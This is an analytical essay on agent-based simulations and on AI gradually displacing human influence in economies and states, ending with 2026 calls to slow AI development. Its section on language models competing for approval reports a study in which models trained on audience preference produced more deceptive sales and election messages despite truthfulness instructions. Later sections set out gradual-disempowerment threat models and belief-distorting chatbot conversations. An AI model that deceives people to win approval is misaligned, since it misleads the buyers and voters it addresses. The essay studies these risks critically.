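Simulated agents that want neighbors of their own type but are indifferent to the other type segregate almost as much as agents that refuse to be outnumbered. Strong segregation therefore does not require hostility, but it does depend on the agents' preferences, because agents with milder demands or a preference for variety do not produce it.

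Schelling's model does not establish why American cities are segregated. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and thought the process he modelled might rank only third in importance, after those two. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online note, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in the United States arose.

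### Smooth preferences and an error in the code

Schelling's pieces have a sharp threshold. A neighbourhood that is 49 per cent alike is unacceptable, and one that is 51 per cent alike is as good as one that is 100 per cent alike. In *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (2006), the sociologists Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare asked whether segregation would persist without this threshold. They simulated a city of 250,000 dwellings and concluded that preferences alone would not produce high segregation if people responded smoothly to small differences in a neighbourhood's makeup, as surveys suggested they did.

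The article won three prizes. Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, tried to reproduce the result and could not. To make sure the mistake was not theirs, they had the code written twice, by different programmers in different languages. Mare eventually acknowledged an error.

The dispute turns on how often people choose at random. In both teams' models, the probability that someone moves to home *j* is

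p(j) = exp(βF(j)) / Σ exp(βF(k))

- F(j) is how attractive the home's neighbourhood is. With smooth preferences, it is the share of neighbours from the person's own group. With a threshold, it is 1 if that share is at least half and 0 otherwise.
- The sum covers all the available homes, k.
- β is the strength of the preference relative to chance. At zero, people choose entirely at random.

Bruch and Mare had concentrated on β = 1 and treated it as a minor departure from Schelling. But if half the empty homes are above the threshold and half below, someone with β = 1 picks a home below it 27 per cent of the time.

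Van de Rijt and colleagues used a city of only two neighbourhoods to show why this matters. If m is one group's share of the first neighbourhood, and the other group's share of the second, its value in the next round is

m(next) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2m − 1)))

Near an even split, each round multiplies any imbalance by β/2. With β = 1, the imbalance roughly halves each round, so even a completely segregated city becomes mixed as m falls from 100 per cent to 73, 61, 56 and on towards 50. With β = 3, a small imbalance at first grows by half each round, and the group eventually makes up about 93 per cent of the neighbourhood. The turning point is β = 2. After a million steps of the full simulation, smooth preferences with little randomness had produced more segregation than Schelling's threshold.

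In *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, Bruch and Mare (2008) published corrected results and conceded that smooth preferences can segregate a city if they are strong enough, but maintained that the shape of preferences still matters. When preferences are weak, threshold preferences produce more segregation than smooth ones. When preferences are strong, both shapes eventually produce about the same level of segregation, but smooth preferences produce it sooner.

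Their corrected simulations include a better test of agent-agnosticism, which changes what people want instead of how sharply they respond. In a 1992 survey in Detroit, white respondents preferred neighbourhoods with more white residents, while black respondents preferred mixed ones. Simulated residents with these preferences became highly segregated. Segregation was very high when everyone had the white respondents' preference for their own group, but it almost vanished when everyone had the black respondents' preferences, with an index of dissimilarity of about 0.1. This index is the share of either group that would have to move to give every neighbourhood the same mix.

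Van de Rijt and colleagues found that even people who prefer diversity can end up segregated if the preference is strong. Bruch and Mare replied that the simulated people were fully satisfied only at exactly 50 per cent, so one newcomer could upset a perfectly mixed neighbourhood. The Detroit respondents were comfortable with a wide range of mixtures, and this tolerance kept mixed areas stable. Segregation therefore still occurs when preferences are smooth rather than sharp, provided they are strong, but not when people are happy in many kinds of mixed neighbourhood.

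### Traders who bid at random

In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder compared human traders with programs that named random prices in a double auction, where buyers and sellers can both make offers at any time. The programs did not learn, remember or try to make money. Their only constraint was a budget rule that stopped buyers from bidding more than the item was worth to them and sellers from asking less than their cost. These "zero-intelligence" traders achieved nearly 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, about as much as the humans. Without the budget rule they achieved much less, and in one market less than half.

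This is strong evidence that the rules of an auction can produce a result that economists had credited to clever traders, but it applies to only one outcome. The computer scientists Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that the average price settles near the level predicted by economic theory for only some supply and demand curves, such as roughly symmetrical ones.

A simple market shows how random traders can achieve every possible gain from trade without reaching the competitive price. Ten buyers each value an item at £100, and thirty sellers can each supply one for £50. With so many spare sellers, competition between profit-seeking traders should push the price down to about £50. Now suppose that traders meet in pairs and name prices at random. The buyer names any price up to £100, the seller names any price from £50 upwards, and they trade halfway between if the bid is at least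 as high as the asking price. All ten buyers eventually get an item, so the market achieves every possible gain. But the average price is £75, because nobody takes advantage of the spare sellers, and adding twenty more sellers would not change it.

Random and profit-seeking traders produce the same total gain but divide it differently. Buyers keep all of it at £50 and half at £75. Cliff and Bruten fixed the problem by giving each program a simple way to adjust its profit margin, so the agents needed only a little more than zero intelligence. For the production web, "the market automates" and "the owners keep the profits" are therefore separate claims that need separate tests.

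### Language models that compete for approval

Unlike random traders, language models can lie about a product, so researchers can use them to study temptations that earlier simulations left out. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each message, and an audience of 20 characters, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

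Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for deception. The results for text feedback are below. Gain is the number of percentage points above an even split in contests against the untrained model.

| Task | Model | Gain in contests won | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
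| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one case, a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. The models behaved this way despite instructions to be truthful.

Deception increased in five of the six rows, but the increases are less dramatic than the percentages in the abstract. The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts, while Llama's disinformation fell. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced Llama's 6.3-point gain raised deception by 5.7 per cent. In the table, Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by about four per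 thousand pitches.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age and income instead of by life stories. The trained models again won more contests in every task. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric again increased on average, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The increase in competitive success was therefore more consistent across models and audiences than the increase in deception.

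Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. This supports the claim that the training made pitches more persuasive, but not the claim that honest sellers would go out of business. The simulated customers never received the watch case, so they could not find out what it was made of, return it or warn anyone else. El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented claims. Their experiment tests only the first half of a control loop, which is whether rewarding persuasion can encourage deception.

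### Simulated social media

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a simple social network to test whether its problems came from the platform's design. They based 500 users on respondents to an American election survey and had GPT-4o-mini decide what each user would post and repost and whom they would follow. After 10,000 steps, about 92 per cent of the links between users with party loyalties connected people on the same side. A tenth of users had at least three quarters of all followers. Users with stronger party loyalties also attracted slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11). A Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 produced the same general pattern.

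They then changed the structure in six ways, most of which had modest effects. Showing posts from strangers in chronological order reduced the concentration of followers from 0.83 to 0.51 on the Gini index, where 0 is complete equality and 1 is complete concentration. But it also increased the advantage partisan users already had. Promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning weakened that advantage and slightly increased links across party lines, but concentrated attention on fewer posts.

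Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, but the basic version of their simulation included a simple one. Half of each user's timeline consisted of posts from strangers, and popular posts were more likely to appear there. Removing this algorithm accounts for the large fall in concentration. The partisan sorting is better evidence for their view, because it persisted through all six changes.

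*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a later, narrower simulation in which 13,835 language-model agents read real posts from Twitter/X under three policies for increasing exposure to verified news. All three policies increased engagement with news, and moving news to the top of the feed worked best. For the policy of adding more news, the change was in the same direction as in a study of human users and of similar size for a given amount of added news. This does not conflict with Larooij and Törnberg's pessimism, because people can read more news without following anyone new.

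### Conventions among copies of one model

The simplest outcome, agreement on a single convention, was also the one least affected by changing the agents. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested groups of 24 agents, each group made up of copies of one language model. In each interaction, two random agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered only their last five games and were not told that they belonged to a group. With all four models tested, the whole group eventually settled on one letter.

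The winning letter depended on the model. Groups favoured particular letters even when single agents showed no preference at first. In one test, agents using a Llama model chose between only Q and M. They began with an even split, but by the third interaction they picked M 56 per cent of the time. Success with M then made agents more likely to pick it in later games, much as early adopters make a technology more likely to be chosen later in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

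The models also differed in how easily a convention could change. Ashery and colleagues added agents who always used the other letter, and measured how many it took to convert the rest. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of the group for one model to 67 per cent for another, depending partly on which letter the group already used. In a third model, the group sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. The claim that a convention will form was true for every model, but a reformer who knew only this could not have predicted whether 2 per cent of the group would be enough to change it.

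Critics objected that the results may only reflect descriptions of such games in the models' training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers the objection but accepts that more work is needed. The groups did settle on conventions even if the critics are right, but the objection matters more for a claim about agents in general, because the four models don't test that claim independently if they learned the same strategy from the same texts.

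### A test for the production web

A researcher could test Critch's central claim, that competition leads to automation whoever runs the companies, in the same way. The formal definition of agent-agnosticism requires a stated structure, outcome, set of line-ups and set of disturbances, so the researcher should fix all four before running anything:

1. Describe the structure. This includes what customers can see, how easily they can switch suppliers, when a company fails and what the law forbids.
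2. List the line-ups. Some should consist of agents likely to break the pattern, such as owners who are loyal to their staff.
3. Define the outcome as a number, for example software making at least 90 per cent of purchasing decisions within twenty simulated years.
4. Choose disturbances, such as a recession, a year-long ban on new automation or the sudden replacement of a third of the owners.
5. Run every combination many times, and report how often the outcome occurs with the least favourable line-up and disturbance as well as on average.
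6. Repeat the runs with the same agents under a different structure, ideally one that blocks the suspected feedback. If competition for customers drives automation, long contracts should slow it down.

The last step lets researchers calculate how much of the variation the structure explains. Suppose the runs produced these average shares of automated decisions (the figures are invented).

| Line-up | Customers switch freely | Long contracts |
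|---|---|---|
| Profit-seekers | 95% | 45% |
| Language model 1 | 90% | 30% |
| Language model 2 | 85% | 15% |
| Owners who copy the most profitable company | 90% | 30% |
| Loyal owners | 10% | 10% |

With the first four line-ups, the average is 90 per cent under free switching and 30 per cent under long contracts. Each is 30 points from the overall average of 60. Across the eight results, the squares of these differences add up to 8 × 30² = 7,200. The squared differences between the individual results and 60 add up to 7,700, so the structure accounts for 94 per cent of the variation. Differences between line-ups account for 5 per cent, and the rest arises because line-ups respond differently to the structure.

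Adding the loyal owners reduces the structure's share from 94 to 49 per cent. The line-ups' share rises to 38 per cent, and the interaction between structure and line-ups accounts for the other 13 per cent. The market works as before, but the researcher has tested it on a wider set of agents. The claim that structure explains 94 per cent is therefore meaningless without a list of the line-ups. The percentage also depends on which structures the researcher compares, since two nearly identical markets would make structure look unimportant.

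A high share does not establish Critch's claim either. Suppose free switching always produced 60 per cent automation and long contracts always produced 20 per cent, whoever ran the companies. The structure would explain all the variation, but no run would reach the 90 per cent that the claim predicts.

### Rules that contain the answer

A programmer can also decide the result without noticing. If automated companies always have lower costs and customers always buy from the cheapest company, automation will win whichever owners the researcher tries. The simulation then only works out the consequences of those two assumptions, and researchers still need to find out whether they are true. Researchers can guard against this by basing the assumptions on data from actual companies and by checking how far they can change them before the outcome disappears. Van de Rijt and colleagues varied β in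 this way and found the turning point that using a single value had hidden.

Language models make this problem harder because nobody can read all of their rules. Larooij and Törnberg describe language-model agents as black boxes, and say that simulations using them are even harder to check against data than ordinary agent-based models. A simulated manager may automate because the market leaves it no alternative, or because its model was trained on thousands of business articles that recommend automation. In the second case, it might automate under long contracts too, which is another reason to change the structure as well as the agents.

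Shared training data also makes it less useful to try several models. If the results of n models all correlate with one another at r, they carry about as much information about the average as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent results. At a correlation of 0.8, four models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.25. A researcher would learn more by adding agents of a different kind, such as programs that choose at random, programs that follow a fixed rule, and people playing for real money.

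## Does it matter whether humans or AI systems fill the roles?

When Marx and Weber wrote about workers and clerks who were easy to replace, they mostly had human replacements in mind. Machines might take over the weaving, but people still had to run the mill and sign the letters. Sa'di (2025) observes in *Whither Sociology of the Vanishing Human* that both individualist and structuralist sociologists have been interested mainly in human subjects. They had little reason to ask how a market or a ministry would treat people if hardly any people worked in it.

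Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well largely because these systems could not run without people. They expect AI to remove that need gradually, without a sudden takeover, until people have permanently lost their influence.

### How taking part has protected people

People steer these systems partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people have had more influence, though less visibly, because the systems depend on their work. An employer has to pay workers enough to attract them, and a government that taxes wages has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated. Every modern economy so far has had this dependence, so it is easy to overlook.

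Their example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas provide it to earn money, and the customer can buy it with wages of their own. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If software did the farming, driving and serving, those workers would lose their wages. Firms would still supply whoever had money, but fewer of their customers would be people spending wages.

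Kulveit and colleagues write that people might live comfortably on dividends or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In a harsher outcome, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford necessities. In one model, wages rise while firms still need people for the remaining tasks, then collapse before automation is complete, so high wages would not show that the danger had passed.

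Culture has also depended on people, since a belief that destroys its believers eventually has no one left to hold it. But "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, spread partly through machines. Users posted their conversations with it, and companies trained later models on data that included those posts. A prompt of a few lines could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model.

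Using one system to fix another can also move the problem to the second system. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, nobody goes hungry, but people then rely for that income on a government that no longer needs them.

### What competition ignores

This argument conflicts with a strong reading of agent-agnosticism, on which nothing important changes when different agents take over the roles. If machines replace the people who make bread in a town's bakeries, the bakeries can compete as before, and the one with the lowest costs can still gain customers, but their competition no longer helps people earn a living by making bread. As long as people filled every role, an observer could easily mistake a benefit of employing people for a benefit of markets.

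Critch's production web is compatible with this argument. Critch explains why AI systems would keep replacing humans, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why that would do so much harm.

### Being needed is not enough

Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need. Slave owners in the American South depended heavily on enslaved workers and denied them almost every right. After the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, landlords needed workers more than before. In England wages rose and serfdom faded, but in much of eastern Europe landlords later bound peasants more tightly to the land.

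Schools are also a doubtful example. Kulveit and colleagues treat public education as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens, and cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars, and argued that they did so to teach obedience.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. Being needed gives people bargaining power where they are free to leave, strike or refuse to fight, and those who now have that power could lose it if AI systems fill their roles.

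Some people also do well without being needed. Pensioners do little paid work, but most rich democracies spend more on pensions than on schools, partly because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners have working relatives, and that elections rely on other people's cooperation. Nobody knows how long votes would keep influencing governments without that cooperation.

### Oil states as a test

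Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work, such as oilfields. Political scientists call them rentier states, because "rent" can mean income from owning something. According to rentier state theory, such a government does not have to tax its citizens, who therefore participate less in politics, and it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI profits to behave similarly.

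The evidence only partly supports a link between oil and weak representation. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic than otherwise similar countries. But they might have been less democratic before anyone found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals had not made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect began only around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the money, and many governments could fund themselves from oil only after nationalising it.

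Kevin Morrison found in 2009 that non-tax revenue made both dictatorships and democracies more stable. This fits the survival of the Gulf monarchies and of democracy in Norway, which discovered its first big oilfield in 1969. If AI revenue works the same way, much will depend on the institutions a country has when the money arrives.

The Gulf also suggests that people can live well without a political voice. In Qatar, foreigners make up more than 90% of the workforce, yet citizens have free schooling and pay no income tax. The foreign workers have far fewer rights, even though the economy needs them.

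Oil is an imperfect guide to AI, because it adds to a government's income without making most people's work less valuable. Suppose a government can spend 20 on schools and health care and collect 60 in taxes on its people's work, or spend 5 and collect 30. (The figures are invented.)

| Value of human work | Left after spending 20 | Left after spending 5 |
|---|---|---|
| As today | 40 | 25 |
| Half | 10 | 10 |
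| A quarter | −5 | 2.5 |
| A tenth | −14 | −2 |

Oil worth 100 would add 100 to both columns, so investing in people would still pay. It would no longer pay if AI cut the value of human work by more than half. If that value fell to a tenth of today's, a government that cared only about money would spend nothing on its people. Norway's experience is therefore only weakly reassuring.

### War and competition between states

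The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects for the money and soldiers they needed for war. In return, subjects gained representation, legal protection and eventually social services. Tilly thought this had happened less in many newer states, whose armies received weapons and money from abroad. A government with enough autonomous weapons could avoid this bargaining even without foreign support.

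Later research limits how far Tilly's account applies. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions whether war makes rulers extract more, since they have reason to take as much as they can regardless of foreign threats. Spruyt points out in *War, Trade, and State Formation* that states outside Europe formed much faster and under far more outside pressure. Similar threats can also have different effects. According to *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016), democracies with strong allies after 1945 responded to military pressure by first cutting taxes and shifting spending towards welfare, and later raising taxes under a new bargain. Autocracies with strong allies raised taxes at once but failed to build lasting fiscal institutions.

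Kulveit and colleagues also draw on a 2015 argument by Allan Dafoe. Scholars who study one invention closely often find that people had real choices about how to use it. Dafoe accepted this, but thought that military and economic competition limited such choices on a larger scale. A society may reject a useful technology for a while, but it risks losing ground to societies that adopt it. Japan's Tokugawa rulers, for example, faced no serious rival after the early seventeenth century and let firearms stagnate for two hundred years. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a modern army within a few decades.

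How long a country can resist adopting a new technology depends on its rivals. *Technological Change and the International System*, which covers two centuries, finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more states. Competition between states is therefore a control loop whose strength varies with the distribution of power.

In "Anarchy as Architect" (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes and colleagues apply similar reasoning to how states treat their own people. They argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people. A technology that seems beneficial can therefore make people worse off if it gives unequal societies an advantage.

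The strength of this argument depends on how close the competition is. In the example of the two budgets, suppose human work has lost three quarters of its value. A government that still spends 20 on its people then has 7.5 less for weapons and computing than a rival that spends 5. If neither has any other income, the first government spends more than it takes in. But if AI brings each of them 100, the first has 95 left for weapons and computing and its rival has 102.5, and the first might well survive that difference.

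### Officials who can refuse

Governments also need officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite Lipsky to argue that officials' discretion ties the state to human values. But in Lipsky's account, officials with too many cases and too little time ration their attention, rely on stereotypes and favour clients who are easy to help. Discretion also allowed one of the two immigration judges in Miami to be harsher than the other.

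Refusal is a stronger check when many people refuse together, because a government can usually replace a general but until now could not easily replace an army. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian would not lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army went in under other officers. That October, security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and East Germany's leader was out of office nine days later.

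### What people hand over to chatbots

Discretion can also disappear while people keep their posts, if they let a machine make their decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of related behavior in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

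The study counts people as disempowered in a situation if they hold false beliefs about it, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm a delusion, decide who was right in a quarrel, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

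One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Over 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but with only four levels, that still leaves room for considerable error.

| What the model found | How often |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations |
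| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% of conversations |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% of conversations |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% of conversations on the topic |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | Under 1% of conversations on the topic |

Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first figure would amount to 76,000. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't identify the cause, which may be a change in who leaves ratings. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains on such ratings may encourage the behaviour.

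The study does not compare Claude with friends, horoscopes or websites, which also mislead people. Nor does it measure the loss of jobs and influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, which can happen even to people who have accurate beliefs and act on their own values. Software development made up about 40 per cent of the conversations and carried little risk by the study's measure, but AI is quickly taking over this work.

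Sharma and colleagues suggest that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone, and that if their work reflects the AI's judgements more than their own, the economy will drift away from human values. The conversations do not test this. A researcher could compare the decisions of firms that rely heavily on AI advice with those of similar firms that do not, and then see which firms grow.

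### Building AI systems that refuse

Developers could try to keep the benefits of human discretion by building AI officials that also refuse improper orders, just as they already train chatbots to turn down some requests. But copies of one model lack the variety of a human workforce. If each of 100 human officers has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order, independently of the rest, the chance that nobody refuses is about 0.6 per cent. If 100 copies of a model have the same 5 per cent chance of refusing but all make the same choice, the chance that none refuses is 95 per cent.

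Better training might make the copies refuse 99 times in 100, which would make them a stronger safeguard than human officers have ever been. But whoever controlled the model could remove the safeguard everywhere with one update. Governments would be tempted to do so since, according to Kulveit and colleagues, part of AI's appeal to them is that it would not challenge authority out of personal conviction.

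Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that could argue for people's interests and keep up with faster competitors. But delegates would face competition too. Like the boards in Critch's account, owners would have a reason to stop insisting on being consulted if delegates that consulted them less got better deals.

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that society could suffer serious harm even if every AI system faithfully followed its user's intentions, because parts that each behave well can still cause harm together. If police send more officers to one district, they record more crime there, and a program that learns from those records sends still more officers. Similarly, an AI system does nothing wrong by helping a citizen comment on a planned law, but millions of such comments could overwhelm an office that expects only as many as people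 have time to write themselves.

Großmann also cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models that their developer had trained on a set of ethical principles. Organisations of several such agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that neither this experiment nor similar ones established that the individual agents were fully aligned to begin with. The worse ethical results may therefore have come from flaws in the agents as well as from their interaction.

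Gradual disempowerment can happen without any such surprise. An AI accountant that does exactly what its employer wants still replaces a human accountant. Making it more trustworthy could speed up the replacement, because employers will hand over more work to software they can rely on.

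## Can the participants halt or redirect the process?

People who are losing influence to AI can object, organise and vote for different rules. Critch doubts that stopping any one company would be enough, but he thinks people can change the structure that companies operate in. Social theorists have long disagreed about when people manage to do this together, and in 2026 the AI industry became a test case.

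### Jedlička's objection

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects to scenarios in which AI gradually takes over while hardly anyone resists. He criticises two in detail, the one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic upheaval and other harms build up until society collapses. He argues that in both scenarios every feedback makes things worse, growing harm never provokes a reaction that slows the process, and people are little more than onlookers.

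He thinks the scenarios leave out several things that have changed the course of earlier technologies:

- Interpretation. People act on what they believe is happening. Customers who think a bank is failing withdraw their money, and it fails. Likewise, if the public blames AI for layoffs, it matters less whether AI caused them.
- Mobilisation. Beliefs can turn into strikes, parties and sabotage. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise more easily than earlier machine-breakers did.
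- Conflict. People whose jobs depend on the AI industry may defend it against people it has displaced.
- Differences between regimes. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party has a tighter grip on companies. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".
- Personal reactions. Some people will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will resist systems that seem to limit their freedom.

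Jedlička's main conclusion is that people may react to very powerful AI before it exists. He calls this a "social singularity", a point at which the expectation of such AI changes politics enough to redirect the technology. A prediction that people will be disempowered could then lead them to prevent that outcome.

A literature review partly supports him. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered politics, social agency or the power of large technology companies. But the review does not cover the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, which was published after the literature search in September 2024.

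### What defenders can answer

Resistance has often failed. In 1812 Parliament made it a capital offence to break textile machinery, and the authorities hanged 17 Luddites at York the following January. Kulveit and colleagues discuss opposition more than Jedlička's summary suggests. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. They also think police with AI could predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on the government.

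Machine-breaking sometimes worked. In 1830 English farm labourers destroyed hundreds of threshing machines in the Swing Riots. The courts punished the labourers severely, but Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that many farmers did not bring the machines back for years. Labour was cheap, so these farmers lost little by doing without them. A manufacturer whose rivals charged lower prices would have been under more pressure to replace broken machines.

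Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power for decades and that societies that escaped earlier dangers may have been lucky. He also accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

A simple model shows why such a delay matters. Suppose people resist automation more as it spreads, because more of them have a grievance, but lose leverage as they do less of the work. If *a* is the automated share of work, the yearly change in percentage points might be

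change = c − k × a × (1 − a)

Here *c* is the push from competition and *k* is how well people organise. If *c* is 2 and *k* is 10 (both figures are invented), automation stops at about 28 per cent. But if people begin to resist only after it has passed 72 per cent, they no longer have enough leverage to stop it. If *c* is above 2.5 and *k* is still 10, they cannot stop it at any stage.

Jedlička and Kulveit and colleagues disagree mainly about these quantities. He expects grievances to produce strong resistance, while they expect leverage to disappear quickly.

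### Polanyi's countermovement

The Hungarian economic historian Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that expanding markets provoke opposition. In the nineteenth century, governments increasingly treated labour, land and money as ordinary goods, although nobody produces them to sell them. This exposed people to unemployment, farm failures and financial crises, and they demanded protection. Polanyi called their response, which included Britain's Factory Acts, a countermovement.

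Karl Polanyi pointed out that Victorian Britain, Bismarck's Germany, republican France and the Habsburg Empire had very different governments. Yet each went through a period of free-market policy and then passed laws on matters such as factory conditions, public health and social insurance. This countermovement against the free market therefore looks fairly agent-agnostic itself. People had to campaign for protection in each country, but the broad result did not depend on one party or ideology.

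Elster's objection to functional explanations applies here, because a society's need for protection does not explain why it gets protection. Polanyi's better explanation is that particular groups, such as landowners and industrial workers, had both a grievance and some power. He thought colonised peoples suffered so badly from European trade partly because they had no government of their own to shield them. Countermovements are also not always humane, and Polanyi regarded fascism as another response to the failure of the market system.

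Polanyi's discussion of the enclosures, in which English landlords fenced off common land, is especially relevant to AI. Tudor and early Stuart governments tried to prevent enclosure and failed. Historians often treated this as proof that the policy was useless, but Polanyi thought it had slowed the change enough for people to find other work. In his view, a government may be able to control the speed of a change even when it cannot control the direction.

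### Why groups fail to act, and when they succeed

The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people with a common interest often do nothing about it. Suppose a new rule would be worth £20 to each of 50 million people, or £1 billion in all, and would cost five companies £100 million each. Someone who gives £50 to the campaign for the rule spends more than they could gain, and will benefit anyway if others fund it. But a company that spends £10 million fighting the rule can expect to gain if this raises the chance of defeating it by more than 10 percentage points. So the companies may defeat the rule even though the public has twice as much at stake.

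Olson thought large groups usually needed "selective incentives" to act together, meaning rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. For example, a union might offer insurance only to its members. Small groups can act without these incentives if one member would benefit enough to provide the shared good alone.

The leading AI companies are a small group, which should make it easier for them to agree on a slowdown. But Olson argued that when competing firms agree to limit production, almost all of them must take part, because any company that stays out can take the others' customers. The last company to join can therefore demand a lot in return.

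Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people can sometimes solve such problems without a government or private ownership. One of her cases was Törbel, a Swiss village whose residents have shared alpine pastures for centuries. Each cattle owner gains by sending up another cow, but too many cows would ruin the grass. Under a rule recorded in 1517, no citizen may send more cows to the pasture than he can feed over the winter, and everyone can easily check whether others comply. A local official fines owners who break the rule and keeps half the money, so he has a reason to look for offenders.

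Törbel's arrangement has outlasted many generations of farmers and officials, which makes it a good example of a protective agent-agnostic process. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to share eight features:

- It is clear who may use the resource, and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most users can help to change the rules.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
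- Penalties start small and increase for repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes cheaply.
- The government accepts their right to organise.
- Larger systems have several layers of organisation.

These features come from comparing cases, so they do not guarantee success. Ostrom's villagers also had time to learn from their mistakes, but the companies might not if one mistake were catastrophic.

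### The calls to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Their stated reason was "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), which is much the same reason the Staffordshire potters gave Parliament in 1863.

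Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company would prefer to race even if it knew the others had slowed down, so an agreement would need penalties. But if each company would slow down once its rivals did, a way to verify that the rivals had slowed down might be enough.

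Some people wanted the companies to act without waiting for legislation. A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted in September called on them to negotiate a common pace that outsiders could verify. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day.

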